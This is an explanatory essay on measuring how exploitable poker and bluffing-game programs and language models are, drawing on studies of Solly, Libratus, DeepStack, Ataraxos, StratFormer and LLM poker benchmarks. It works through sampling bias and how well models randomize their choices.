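Elo ratings, which are used in chess, give each player a single number, on the assumption that a higher-rated player should beat a lower-rated one. Elo would rate these three players equally and predict even matches, although every match has a favourite. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) compares search programs across more than 400 games using methods that avoid this assumption. AlphaRank models a population whose members keep switching to strategies that do well against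 the others, and ranks each strategy by how common it is in the long run. Soft Condorcet Optimization combines the results into one rating per program without requiring the programs to form a consistent order. Both methods handle cycles better than Elo does, but their ratings still depend on which programs took part.

The researchers also warn that a program developed against unchanging opponents may learn to beat those opponents' particular flaws. Their training system therefore replaces each opponent with the current champion once the new programs stop improving against it. This strengthens the opponents over time but does not guarantee that any of them will find a given weakness.

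Public rankings of language models at poker have the same limitation. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues asked models to write poker programs, which then played each other in six-player tournaments. Claude 4 Sonnet's programs came first, and the leading models tended to write balanced or aggressive players, while lower-ranked models tended to write more defensive ones. Aggressive play may be better in general, or the field may have contained many players that folded too much, as in the tournament with two folders. Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, another comparison of language models at no-limit hold'em, found no dominant model.

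### Profiting from other players' mistakes

Win rates measure the ability to profit from other players' errors, a skill that exploitability leaves out. In the first table, the player with zero exploitability scores −1/18 against every opponent. Against someone who always folds queens, bluffing with every jack scores +1/18, an improvement of 1/9 of a chip per hand. A player who recognises this weakness and starts bluffing with every jack is playing better against that opponent, even though their exploitability rises from zero to 2/9.

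Raw winnings are a poor measure of this skill because some opponents make few mistakes. Murgoci and colleagues therefore also divide a program's winnings by what a best response would win from the same opponent. A result of 1 means the program won as much as possible. By this measure, winning 0.4 big blinds per hand from a cautious Leduc player who can lose at most 0.52 is better than winning 0.8 from a random player who can lose 2.375.

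The program AlphaExploitem learns to adapt to an opponent by using a record of their earlier hands together. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. One part summarises each past hand and another looks for patterns across the summaries, while separate networks handle the current hand. The program trained against strong and weak earlier versions of itself and a set of deliberately flawed players. The researchers tested it against those players and others it had never played, with and without access to the record.

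The table gives the average winnings per hand. Some published figures are in "chips" and others in "big blinds", but these appear to be the same unit, since the value for random play in Leduc matches the one given earlier in chips. The top row averages the published values for individual opponents.

| Player | Leduc, familiar opponents | Leduc, new opponents | Kuhn, familiar opponents | Kuhn, new opponents |
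|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 1.53 | 1.92 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| AlphaExploitem | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| AlphaExploitem without the record | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Equilibrium strategy | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Dividing these averages shows that, in Leduc, AlphaExploitem won about 72% of what was available from familiar opponents and 60% from new ones. The equilibrium strategy won 27% and 28%, respectively. About half of AlphaExploitem's winnings depended on access to earlier hands. Without that access, it did no better than the equilibrium strategy against new opponents.

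The equilibrium strategy did much better here than against the opponents that Caen and colleagues built, probably because many of the players in this test make value mistakes. One of them folds 95% of the time whatever it holds. Equilibrium play wins money from such a player without adapting, so a win rate against this pool combines general competence with the ability to exploit particular opponents. The share that comes from adapting is easier to see against opponents from whom equilibrium play wins nothing.

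The opponents in Caen and colleagues' own test allow that comparison. Their program, StratFormer, also uses a transformer to read the history of play, along with running counts of how often the opponent folds, calls and raises in different situations. During training, it learns from a weighted mixture of two teachers. One is the equilibrium strategy, and the other is the best response to the current opponent. If ε is the opponent's exploitability in big blinds per hand, the weight on the equilibrium is

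λ(ε) = 0.35 · max(0, 1 − ε/0.40)

Against opponents who can lose 0.40 or more, the program therefore learns only the best response, and it stays closer to equilibrium against better ones. The next table shows some results in big blinds per hand. "Gain" compares StratFormer with the equilibrium strategy on the same deals.

| Opponent | Exploitability | StratFormer's winnings | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
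| Equilibrium strategy | 0 | −0.086 | −0.050 |
| Over-caller, weaker bias | 0.23 | −0.165 | −0.171 |
| Passive, stronger bias | 0.33 | +0.117 | +0.139 |
| Over-caller, stronger bias | 0.53 | +0.019 | +0.013 |
| Loose aggressive, stronger bias | 0.60 | +0.220 | +0.193 |
| Maniac, stronger bias | 1.26 | +0.839 | +0.821 |

Across all twelve flawed opponents, StratFormer gained 0.106 on average. Nearly two-thirds of the total gain came from the strongly biased maniac, and without that opponent the average falls to 0.041. A best response would have won 0.46 on average, more than four times as much as StratFormer. StratFormer did worst against the mild over-caller, where trying to exploit the opponent lost more than it gained. Caen and colleagues suggest that it bluffed too often against a player who rarely folds.

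The researchers also trained a version that learned only from best responses. It gained about as much, 0.102, but did worse against the equilibrium strategy, scoring −0.101 rather than −0.050. A version that gave both teachers equal weight throughout did slightly better than breaking even against the equilibrium strategy, but averaged 0.042 less than equilibrium play against the flawed opponents. These comparisons suggest a trade-off between safety and profit, although each alternative version was tested only once, over 1,500 hands per opponent.

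Both teams test the safety of their programs in matches against an equilibrium strategy and conclude that the programs stay reasonably close to equilibrium play. But such matches don't measure frequency mistakes, which a program that has learned to exploit opponents makes on purpose. StratFormer's small loss to the equilibrium strategy suggests that it makes few serious value mistakes. An evaluator who wanted to know how much it could lose while exploiting someone would have to calculate a best response to the way it plays after a given history, which is feasible in Leduc.

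Departing from equilibrium to exploit an opponent is risky when the opponent can change its play. In the Kuhn example, the player who bluffs with every jack scores +1/18 as long as the opponent keeps folding queens. If the opponent notices and starts to call, the score drops to −5/18, well below what equilibrium play would have earned. Almost all the flawed opponents in these two tests played the same way throughout, so they never took advantage of a program's departures from equilibrium.

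## What do matches against human players measure?

Human opponents can change how they play once they notice a pattern. Experienced players also know what too much bluffing looks like, and prize money gives them a reason to search for weaknesses. A match against people starts like a match against a fixed opponent, but if it lasts long enough and the humans learn enough, their winnings may approach those of a best response.

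In Kuhn poker, we can estimate how long that takes. Suppose the first player bets every king and every jack. A human in the second seat starts with equilibrium play, calling a bet with a third of their queens, and wins an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. By the earlier estimate, the human needs about 16 calls with a queen to distinguish the advantage of calling from luck. They hold a queen in a third of hands and call with a third of those, so 16 calls take about 144 hands. From then on, the human calls with every queen and wins an average of 5/18 of a chip per hand, the most anyone can win from this player.

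| Hands played in the second seat | Human's average winnings, chips per hand |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.056 |
| 144 | 0.056 |
| 500 | 0.214 |
| 3,000 | 0.267 |
| Best response from the start | 0.278 |

Over 20 hands, the human's expected result is the same as it would be against a flawless bluffer. Smaller mistakes take much longer to find. If the first player bluffs with only half their jacks, the human needs 128 calls, or about 1,500 hands, to find the mistake. A perceptive player might act on a hunch much sooner, but the hunch might be wrong.

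### Solly against language models, experts and trained attackers

Dewey and colleagues tested Solly, the Liar's Poker agent, against all three kinds of opponent. Solly learned by playing billions of hands against itself, and its policy stays fixed during a match. In the two-player game, the winner of each hand takes one unit from the loser, shown as one dollar in the table.

| Game | Opponent | Hands | Hands won by Solly | Solly's result per 100 hands, with standard error |
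|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x3, two players | GPT-4.1 | 1,000 | 60% | +$19 ± 3 |
| 3x3, two players | OpenAI o3 | 1,000 | 55% | +$9 ± 3 |
| 3x3, two players | Elite humans | 100 | 48% | −$4 ± 10 |
| 3x3, two players | Trained best response | 1,000 | 44% | −$12 ± 3 |
| 5x5, two players | Elite humans | 100 | 55% | +$10 ± 10 |
| 3x3, three players | Two elite humans | 100 | 54% | +$17 ± 15 |

The researchers drew the human players from a group of seven who had played Liar's Poker on Wall Street in the 1980s and 1990s, often for thousands of dollars. The players estimated that they had each played 40,000 to 50,000 hands. Five of them each played only 20 hands against Solly in two-player matches. That gave them almost no experience of Solly, so these matches barely test whether a human can learn to exploit it.

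The 100 hands also say little about who is better. Because each hand brings +1 or −1, the standard deviation is close to 1 and the standard error over n hands is about 1/√n, or 0.1 for 100 hands. A 95% interval for Solly's result in the 3x3 game therefore runs from about −$24 to +$16 per 100 hands. That range includes Solly's results against both o3 and the trained attacker. If Solly's true average is −0.04 units per hand, the number of hands that would put it 1.96 standard errors from zero is

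n = (1.96 / 0.04)² ≈ 2,400

Even then, luck would hide the difference about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 4,900 hands, or 700 for each of the seven players. Dewey and colleagues conclude that Solly plays at an elite human level, winning over half its hands. Their results are also compatible with Solly being clearly worse than these players at the 3x3 game.

How the hands ended is more informative. A player wins either by making a correct bid that the opponent challenges or by challenging an incorrect bid. Solly's win rate multiplied by the share of its wins that came from bids gives the fraction of all hands in which the opponent challenged a correct bid. That fraction was about 50% against GPT-4.1, 39% against o3, 20% against the humans and 15% against the attacker. With 100 hands, the standard error of the human figure is about 4 percentage points. The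 sample is too small to rank the humans and the language models by money won, but it clearly shows that the humans challenged correct bids less often.

### The trained attackers

For these tests, Dewey and colleagues froze Solly's policy and used DQN to train a separate attacker for each seat as an approximate best response. Each attacker used a neural network with three hidden layers of 64 units and trained for one million steps. It stored its last 100,000 moves and their outcomes, and learned from them in batches of 32. During training it sometimes chose actions at random, with a probability that fell to 10%. In tests it always took the action with the highest estimated value.

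The two-player result is four standard errors from zero. If both seats came up equally often, the game value cancels out, and Solly is exploitable for at least about 0.12 units per hand, give or take sampling error. The researchers also tried an attacker with layers four times as wide, and it won no more. This makes it less likely that the original attacker's network was too small, but a different training method might still have produced a stronger attacker.

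Solly did worst against the attacker, relative to its other opponents, when it held three of a kind, the strongest hand. It won 70% of those hands against the attacker, about 90% against the language models and 100% against the humans. Only one hand in nine is three of a kind, so the human figure probably rests on about 11 hands. The gap may be because Solly makes some bids mainly with its strongest hands and too rarely as bluffs, and the attacker learned not to challenge them. A human could hardly detect such a pattern from two or three examples.

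In the three-player game, a successful bidder wins one unit from each opponent. Solly won an average of 0.17 units per hand against two humans, with a standard error of 0.15. The p-value was 0.27, so a result at least this far from zero would occur about 27% of the time if Solly and the humans played equally well. An average of 0.17 would be two standard errors from zero after about 300 hands.

The researchers then trained attackers against two copies of Solly. When Solly had trained by self-play for only 10,000 steps, an attacker won about 1.0 unit per hand. Against later versions, an attacker won about 0.25 units per hand, with similar results in all three seats, so each copy of Solly lost about 0.125. That is close to Solly's loss in the two-player game, but with three players the figure does not measure a shortfall from a guaranteed game value.

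Solly's bluffing also went against long-held expert opinion, which considered it unwise to raise one's own challenged bid often. Solly did so in about 33% of hands in three-player games, compared with 8% for each human. The match result was so close to what luck could produce that a longer match would be needed to judge whether the experts are right.

Solly's results depend heavily on who else is playing. It had beaten o3 one-on-one, but lost 3 units per 100 hands at a three-player table with two copies of o3. One copy won 15 units per 100 hands and the other lost 12. Dewey and colleagues suspect that o3's bids closely reflected its hand, and that this helped the copy that acted next.

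In another experiment, the researchers gave newer language models Solly's action probabilities for their own hand at each decision. Most of them did better against Solly as a result, and some won overall. GPT-5.4 also used 932 tokens (the units of text that such models produce) per decision instead of 4,049. The researchers credit the wins to the models' own reasoning, since copying Solly should produce an even match. But most of these matches had only 200 hands, which gives a standard error of about $7 per 100 hands. The researchers also did not tell the models that their opponent used the same policy, so the experiment did not test how well they could play with full knowledge of Solly.

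### DeepStack and Libratus

The matches that made poker programs famous involved far more hands. In late 2016, Moravčík and colleagues recruited 33 professionals from 17 countries to play DeepStack online. Each had four weeks to play 3,000 hands, and the top three finishers won 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars. Eleven players completed all their hands, one of them after the deadline.

Over all 44,852 hands, DeepStack won 492 ± 220 mbb/h in chips, or 486 ± 40 after correction with AIVAT (95% intervals). It beat ten of the eleven finishers by a statistically significant margin. The exception was Martin Sturc, who lost an estimated 70 ± 119 mbb/h, although he won 515 ± 575 in chips.

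DeepStack's strategy did not change between opponents, yet its corrected winnings from the eleven players who finished ranged from 70 to 1,009 mbb/h. Two of them lost more than they would have by folding every hand. This suggests that mistakes by some opponents contributed a good deal to DeepStack's large average win. Participants could play up to four hands at once, and those who fell well behind had little chance of a prize, so some may not have searched hard for weaknesses. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, also point out that these professionals were not specialists in the two-player game.

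Their own program, Libratus, faced four specialists in Pittsburgh in January 2017. Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou played 120,000 hands in total over 20 days for a $200,000 prize pool. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and the remaining $120,000 depended on how far each player finished ahead of the worst of the four, so all of them had money at stake throughout.

Libratus beat all four players, winning 147 mbb/h overall. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, it finished $1,766,250 ahead in chips. Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002, calculated as if the hands were independent. They acknowledge that both sides adapted during the match and offer the p-value mainly as a guide to how much luck was involved.

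The professionals found bets that Libratus had not prepared for. In the first two betting rounds, it mostly followed a strategy computed in advance and rounded bets outside that strategy to a nearby size. Each night, Libratus chose three new bet sizes based on how often the professionals had used them in the first betting round and how far they were from sizes already in its strategy. It computed equilibrium responses to them and added any that were ready by morning. It also varied its own bet sizes by up to 8% at random between hands, so the professionals had to keep adjusting.

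These repairs make the result harder to interpret as evidence about exploitability, because exploitability is a property of a fixed policy. The professionals played enough hands to learn about Libratus, but the program kept changing. Their loss shows that Libratus with nightly repairs was too strong for them over 20 days. Without the repairs, it might have done worse as the match went on.

Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability exactly in smaller poker games. In one game, a program that rounded an opponent's unfamiliar bets was exploitable for 1,465 mbb/h, while one that computed a fresh response was exploitable for 119 mbb/h. This result supports the design of Libratus, which computed fresh responses in the later betting rounds, but a match against humans cannot measure how exploitable the full program is.

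### Stratego and a champion who could study his opponent

In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and an opponent usually learns what a piece is only when it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. Local best response and the search-based ABR described earlier would require an evaluator to list them all, which is impossible, so human matches matter more here than in poker.

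DeepMind (2022) describes its Stratego program DeepNash as very hard to exploit and links this to its all-time top-three ranking on the online platform Gravon. But the ranking reflects only results against the people who played there.

A newer program, Ataraxos, faced a more demanding test. In *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) claim that it plays at a "vastly superhuman" level. In July 2025 it played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, losing one and drawing four, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*. Between equally strong players, a split at least as lopsided as 15 to 1 in the decisive games would occur only about once in 2,000 such series.

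The designers told Niemeijer that Ataraxos would not adapt to him. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), a retitled version of the paper, explains that they chose a long series partly to give him a chance to find and exploit weaknesses. The games took three weeks, according to Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026), so he could study Ataraxos between them. At the world championship that August, Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

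Niemeijer's loss to Ataraxos over 20 games of Stratego is better evidence of robustness than 20 hands of Liar's Poker, because a Stratego game can last hundreds of moves and gives a player much more to study. But strong Stratego play requires randomization, and in each game the player sees only one of the arrangements that the program might have chosen. Twenty games are enough to show that Ataraxos was much stronger than Niemeijer in that series, but they leave its policy untested in most situations.

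Spider's Web's *AI nauczyła się blefować. Najlepsi ludzie nie dali jej rady* (2026) reports that Ataraxos uses some common bluffs less often than people do, but takes risks that experienced players usually avoid. A player can therefore beat experts at a bluffing game without using their favourite bluffs more often than they do.

### If experts can't beat it, is it hard to exploit?

Limit hold'em, where researchers can calculate exploitability exactly, shows that a program can beat professionals and still be highly exploitable. Moravčík and colleagues note that the program Polaris defeated a team of professionals in 2008. The 2008 version of Polaris in the earlier comparison with Cepheus had an exploitability of 235 mbb/h, more than four times the 50 mbb/h that a strong professional aims to win. The professionals could learn about this weakness only by playing against the program.

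When humans do win, their average winnings give a lower bound on exploitability, just as LBR's do, unless the win was due to luck. Claudico, the predecessor of Libratus, lost to a team of professionals by 91 mbb/h over 80,000 hands in 2015. Moravčík and colleagues cite this match to show that even 80,000 hands may not separate players of quite different skill. Claudico's loss is also much smaller than the 3,000 mbb/h or more that LBR won from other programs that relied on a simplified game.

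Some design choices can improve a program's match results while making it easier to exploit. When Brown and Sandholm removed rarely used actions from part of Libratus's precomputed strategy, its result against Baby Tartanian8, the 2016 competition winner, went from −8 ± 15 to +18 ± 21 mbb/h. The margins overlap, but the researchers say this kind of trimming usually helps against programs that don't adjust. They also say it raises exploitability by making the strategy more predictable, and the full Libratus did not use it in the last two betting rounds. Solly's designers similarly set every action probability below 3% to zero during play, to prevent rare disastrous moves. A human who plays 20 hands has almost no chance of noticing that an action never occurs.

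Low exploitability limits how much a program can lose to people in the long run, but it doesn't determine how much the program would win from them. Cepheus, for example, would lose less than 1 mbb/h to any human in the long run if the players took equal turns in each seat. A more exploitable program that adapts to people's habits could still win more money from them than Cepheus would.

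## How exploitable are the bluffs of language models?

An evaluator can look up Solly's action probabilities at any information set. A language model usually returns only an action, such as "bet", so the evaluator has to estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times. The answers also depend on the wording of the question, so two evaluators who give a model the same cards but describe the game differently may measure different policies.

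### One model, many policies

In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) had three open models play five small games, including Kuhn poker, Leduc and Liar's Dice with one die per player, against four opponents. The models were versions of Qwen2.5, OLMo-2 and Mistral-Nemo with 12 to 14 billion parameters. In the main runs, the researchers set the temperature to 0, which makes a model always give its most likely reply. At that setting, OLMo took the same action in Kuhn poker whatever card it held and whatever its opponent had done.

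This pattern disappeared at a temperature of 0.2, which adds a little randomness. One random departure is enough to break a constant pattern, so this doesn't show that OLMo's actions had begun to depend on its card. An earlier version of the prompt had produced almost the reverse result in Kuhn poker, where Mistral's actions were constant and OLMo's mostly varied. When the researchers reversed the order in which the prompt listed the legal actions, between 19% and 27% of each model's decisions changed.

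When Kingston and colleagues gave the models a memory of past play (a summary of earlier hands and a transcript of recent ones), the share of OLMo's decisions in Kuhn poker that followed a constant pattern fell from 100% to 29%. They did not check whether unrelated text of the same length would have had the same effect.

An action's name can affect how likely a language model is to choose it. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested Llama 3.1 70B in games with two actions called A and B. The model often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the better action, but gave B a much lower probability when B was better. Listing B first made little difference, because the model's preference depended on the letter.

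Exploitability describes a model together with its prompt, settings and tools. To measure it, an evaluator fixes all of these and the exact model version, and starts every hand with no memory of earlier ones. The evaluator then asks the model for its action many times at each information set and calculates a best response to the observed frequencies, as for any other program. Finally, the evaluator plays that response against the live model on new hands.

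The evaluator doesn't need to sample information sets that the model's own play rules out. For example, a model that always bets with a king never has to respond to a bet after checking with one. If the model's weights are public, the evaluator can also read the probability of each action directly, as Kingston and colleagues did. This works only if the model answers without reasoning first. Otherwise, its action depends on the reasoning it happens to write, so the evaluator has to sample complete replies.

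### Sampling noise looks like a weakness

Suppose a model plays the first seat of Kuhn poker perfectly, betting every king, no queens and a third of its jacks. The evaluator knows everything about this policy except the bluffing frequency b, and asks for the model's opening action with a jack 200 times. The standard error of the estimate is

√(1/3 · 2/3 / 200) ≈ 0.033

The formula from the exact calculation, E₁(b) = (1/6) max(1/3 − b, 2b − 2/3), is zero at b = 1/3 and positive on either side. Errors in both directions therefore raise the calculated exploitability and never cancel out. For a bell-shaped error with standard error σ, the average false exploitability is

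(1/6) · (1 + 2) · σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.2σ ≈ 0.007 chips per hand

If the evaluator also has to estimate how often the model calls with a queen after checking, estimating that from another 200 samples adds 0.007 to the bias. Taking four times as many samples only halves the bias.

Playing the chosen response on fresh hands removes this upward bias. Against a model that bluffs with exactly a third of its jacks, calling and folding with a queen earn the same. The evaluator therefore wins 1/18 of a chip per hand on average, whichever one noise leads it to choose, and the measured exploitability is correctly zero. The table compares the two methods, in chips per hand, when the evaluator has 200 of the model's replies with a jack and knows the rest of the model's policy.

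| True bluffing frequency b | True exploitability | Average estimate from the 200 replies | Average result on fresh hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 | 0.007 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 0.4 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.021 |
| 1/2 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.056 |

When the mistakes are small, the result on fresh hands is too low because noise sometimes makes the wrong reply look best. This happens about 30% of the time at b = 0.35. Reporting both figures is useful because, on average, the true value lies between them.

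Because of luck in the cards, it takes about 3,000 new hands for an exploitability of 0.056 to be two standard errors above zero, and about 280,000 for 0.006. A more efficient method is to ask the model for new replies and calculate what the response would win over all six deals. With 200 new replies, the standard error is at most about 0.012, compared with 0.060 for playing 600 complete hands, which contain about 200 jacks. A shorter live match is still worthwhile, because the model may act differently during a hand than when answering isolated questions.

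Leduc has 936 information sets, so sampling the model 200 times at each would take 187,200 replies. Merging hands that differ only in suit would reduce the total to 57,600, but the evaluator would first have to check that the model plays those hands the same way.

GPT-5.4 cost about 38 cents per hand in the GTO Wizard benchmark. If one decision in Leduc cost a third of that, the full 187,200 replies would cost about $24,000. Small open models are far cheaper to run, and Kingston and colleagues collected 1.19 million decisions from theirs in just the runs without memory.

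### Small open models

Those decisions show that the three models often failed to vary their actions with the situation, a more basic failure than choosing the wrong bluffing frequency. The researchers could check for this in 38 combinations of model, game and opponent, at temperature 0 and without memory, where the equilibrium strategy's action depended on the situation. In ten of them, the model's action never changed. Nine of the ten were in poker: OLMo against all four opponents in Kuhn, Mistral against all four in Leduc, and OLMo against one in Leduc.

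An opponent learns nothing about such a player's hand from its bets. In Kuhn poker, a first player who bets every hand has an exploitability of 5/18, as calculated earlier. One who checks every hand and folds to any bet loses the ante every time, for an exploitability of 17/18. Qwen did better in that its actions in Kuhn poker always depended on the situation, but this doesn't show that it bluffed at a sensible frequency.

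Kingston and colleagues also scored what they call randomisation, measuring how much worse each of a model's actions was than the best available one, assuming equilibrium play from then on. They compared each model's score with that of a player who acts at random. Without memory, Qwen scored better than the random player in 16 of 20 combinations of game and opponent, Mistral in 12 and OLMo in nine. OLMo scored clearly worse than the random player in seven.

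Despite its name, this score tests for value mistakes, as the GTO Wizard benchmark does. It misses most frequency mistakes, because a model that always picks the same one of two equally good actions gets a perfect score. The researchers chose it partly because it still works for a model that never varies its answer.

To bluff and call well, a player must also learn something from the opponent's bets. Kingston and colleagues therefore asked the models, separately from their actions, how likely each of the opponent's possible hidden cards or dice was. They measured errors by how much probability would have to move to correct the answer. For example, a player with a queen who faces a bet from the equilibrium bluffer should give a jack a probability of 1/4 and a king 3/4. An answer of 1/2 for each is off by 1/4.

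Across all the games, the models' answers were off by 0.25 to 0.29 on average. Never updating the correct probabilities from a player's first decision would have given an error of only 0.17 to 0.18. After the first decision, when the correct answer had usually changed, the models' average error was about 0.42.

Opponents can exploit errors like these. If the second player in Kuhn poker treats a bet as no evidence about the first player's card, calling with a queen seems to break even while folding loses a chip, so the second player always calls with a queen. A first player who never bluffs then wins 1/18 of a chip per hand instead of losing 1/18. The second player's exploitability is therefore 1/9.

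The models' actions also only loosely matched their own stated probabilities. On average, Qwen gave 53% of its probability to actions that were best given the probabilities it had stated, compared with 43% for Mistral and 39% for OLMo. Choosing at random would have given 36% to 38%. The prompts may explain part of this mismatch, because the prompt about hidden cards assumed an unexploitable opponent, while the prompt about actions did not mention the opponent's style. The researchers do not calculate a best response to any model's whole policy, although their records are probably detailed enough to do so in Kuhn poker.

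### Information that the models hold but do not use

Sobotka and colleagues looked for the same gap inside three larger open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They trained simple linear predictors, called probes, to read facts such as the opponent's strategy or hidden card from a model's internal activity just before it chose an action. In four of five tests, the probes were more accurate than the model's own answers when it was asked directly. One of these tests used a version of Kuhn poker with three players, 20 cards and three betting rounds.

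The researchers then calculated what the models could have earned by acting on this information in repeated two-action games against an opponent that chose its actions with fixed probabilities. A best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's actual play in about 95% of games. The size of the loss is more informative than how often it occurs, because a model loses a little whenever it gives the worse action any probability. Llama closed only 34% of the gap between random and optimal play, and acting on the probe's estimate would have closed almost all of the rest.

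The best response in this experiment is the one the model should have played against its opponent. The winnings it missed by playing differently therefore measure its ability to exploit others rather than its own exploitability. The model's preference for the letter A does bear on its exploitability, since an opponent who knew about it could predict the model's actions.

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* describes a similar gap between reasoning and action. In one hand, Qwen2.5-3B correctly reasoned that a three and a ten were weak and that it should fold, then raised. An opponent cannot distinguish this raise from a planned bluff, so both count equally toward the bluffing frequency used to compute a best response.

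*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* reports match results for older models over 100 games per opponent. In Leduc, GPT-4.1-mini won 60.5 chips from DQN but lost 24 to a near-equilibrium strategy computed with CFR+. GPT-4o won 53 from DQN and lost 8 to the CFR+ strategy. Luck could easily explain the difference between the two losses, since a player can win or lose up to 14 chips in a single game.

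The results in limit hold'em were much worse. Against a program trained with a neural version of CFR, GPT-4.1-mini lost 205 chips and GPT-4o lost 167. Both models made serious mistakes, since folding every hand would have lost at most 150 chips with blinds of one and two.

The same researchers built ToolPoker, which trains a language model to query an external solver for an equilibrium action and then explain it. If the model copied the solver perfectly, it would be exactly as exploitable as the solver's strategy. A test of such a system must therefore include the solver, and its result would be weak evidence about the model alone. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) also starts from solver output and turns it into readable decision rules, on the grounds that neither human examples nor a model's own explanations reliably capture a full mixed strategy.

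### Frontier models

The most direct evidence on the strongest models comes from *GENSTRAT* (2026), a benchmark of strategic reasoning that includes 27 games with known equilibria. The frontier models broke even against equilibrium play, and almost all their moves were best responses to it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose an action with no loss in value 99% of the time. For most other frontier models, this rate fell to 87–95% in the hardest games.

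However, at information sets where the equilibrium calls for a mixture, the strongest models nearly always gave the more common action. GPT-6 Astra changed its answer at only 9% of these information sets.

In Kuhn poker, a first player who always takes the more common action never bluffs with a jack and always calls with a queen after checking. The opponent's best response is to fold queens to every bet and never bluff with a jack. The exploitability is 1/18 for each mistake, or 1/9 in total. If the player always took the rarer action instead, it would be 2/9 for each mistake. *GENSTRAT* reports that weaker models settle on the rarer action more often.

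The benchmark's designers calculated how much a best-responding opponent could win from each model's choices at these information sets, assuming the model played the equilibrium everywhere else. Such an opponent could win about 0.02 chips per deal against GPT-6 Astra, 0.06 on average against the top group of models and 0.13 against the weakest group.

These figures measure only frequency mistakes. The models' full exploitability also includes value mistakes and the ways errors at different information sets can combine. The true total may not be much higher for GPT-6 Astra, which makes few value mistakes, but it could be for models that choose a losing action 5% to 13% of the time in hard games.

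*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) takes a more complete measurement in a simpler game. In matching pennies, two players each choose one of two sides. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. The study uses an asymmetric version with unequal prizes, so the right mixture of the two sides is not always half and half. Nobody can bluff because there are no hidden cards, but the game tests the mixing that good bluffing requires.

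For each prompt, the study uses half of the model's replies to choose the opponent's best action and the other half to score it. This avoids the upward bias described above. The table shows how much the opponent gains, as a percentage of its equilibrium payoff, with 95% confidence intervals. In one condition, the model could use a randomizer.

| Model | Without a randomizer | With a randomizer |
|---|---|---|
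| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9 (13.3 to 18.5) | 6.6 (4.0 to 9.2) |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5 (20.2 to 22.8) | 3.9 (2.1 to 5.8) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6 (17.9 to 29.3) | 3.7 (−1.9 to 9.3) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1 (21.3 to 26.9) | 11.1 (8.9 to 13.3) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8 (20.1 to 31.4) | −1.5 (−7.3 to 4.3) |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2 (53.4 to 59.0) | 13.7 (10.1 to 17.3) |

All six models were clearly exploitable without a randomizer. When they had one, the opponent's gain fell by more than half in every case, and for Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna it was no longer distinguishable from zero. This suggests that much of the problem is producing random choices rather than working out the right odds. This analysis was defined after the replies had been read, so it needs confirmation on new data. The study did not test GPT-6 Astra.

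The same distinction may explain why an informal test from June 2026 reached a more favourable conclusion. In *Game-theoretic reasoning scales in general and with test-time compute*, weyxie gave three Claude models simplified versions of the last betting round in poker. The tests measured how much the models lost against equilibrium play, how much they lost against a best response and how well they could exploit a fixed strategy. All three models did poorly without reasoning. With reasoning, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 did well on all three measures, but Haiku 4.5 still did poorly.

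The post gives no figures and does not explain how the author recorded the models' strategies. If the models stated their strategies as percentages, a good result would show that they could calculate the right mixture, but not that they would follow it over many hands. A model could correctly calculate that it should bluff with a third of its jacks, then check every time because checking is the more likely action.

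Reasoning also helped in Sobotka and colleagues' tests of commercial models. GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without reasoning, favoured the letter B, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned first and showed little preference for either letter. GPT-5.4 mini failed to best respond to its own stated estimate of the opponent's strategy in only 8.5% of trials with two actions, but in 28.1% with three, so good results in the smallest games may not carry over to slightly larger ones.

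Nobody appears to have published the full exploitability of a frontier language model in a complete bluffing game, even Kuhn poker, which has only 12 information sets. Sampling the model 200 times at each one would take 2,400 replies, plus fresh replies to check the result.

### Models that adapt between hands

All of this assumes the model can't see earlier hands. If it can, its bluffing frequency may depend on them, and a single estimate of b can be badly misleading. Suppose a model bluffs with every jack in every third hand and no others. Overall, it bluffs with a third of its jacks, so an evaluator who pooled all the hands would calculate an exploitability of zero. An opponent who noticed the pattern would call with queens in every third hand, winning an average of 5/18 of a chip per hand, and fold them in the others, winning an average of 1/9. The average over all hands is 1/6, so the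 true exploitability is 1/6 − 1/18 = 1/9.

An adapting model still has a policy in the formal sense, with one set of action probabilities for each possible history of the match. A best response to that policy exists, but nobody could estimate it by sampling every situation. A hand of Kuhn poker can follow any of five betting sequences, so ten hands can produce 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, histories, even without counting revealed cards.

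An evaluator can instead train an opponent that remembers earlier hands and report how much it wins over a match of a stated length. Training such an opponent is harder than attacking a fixed policy like Solly's.

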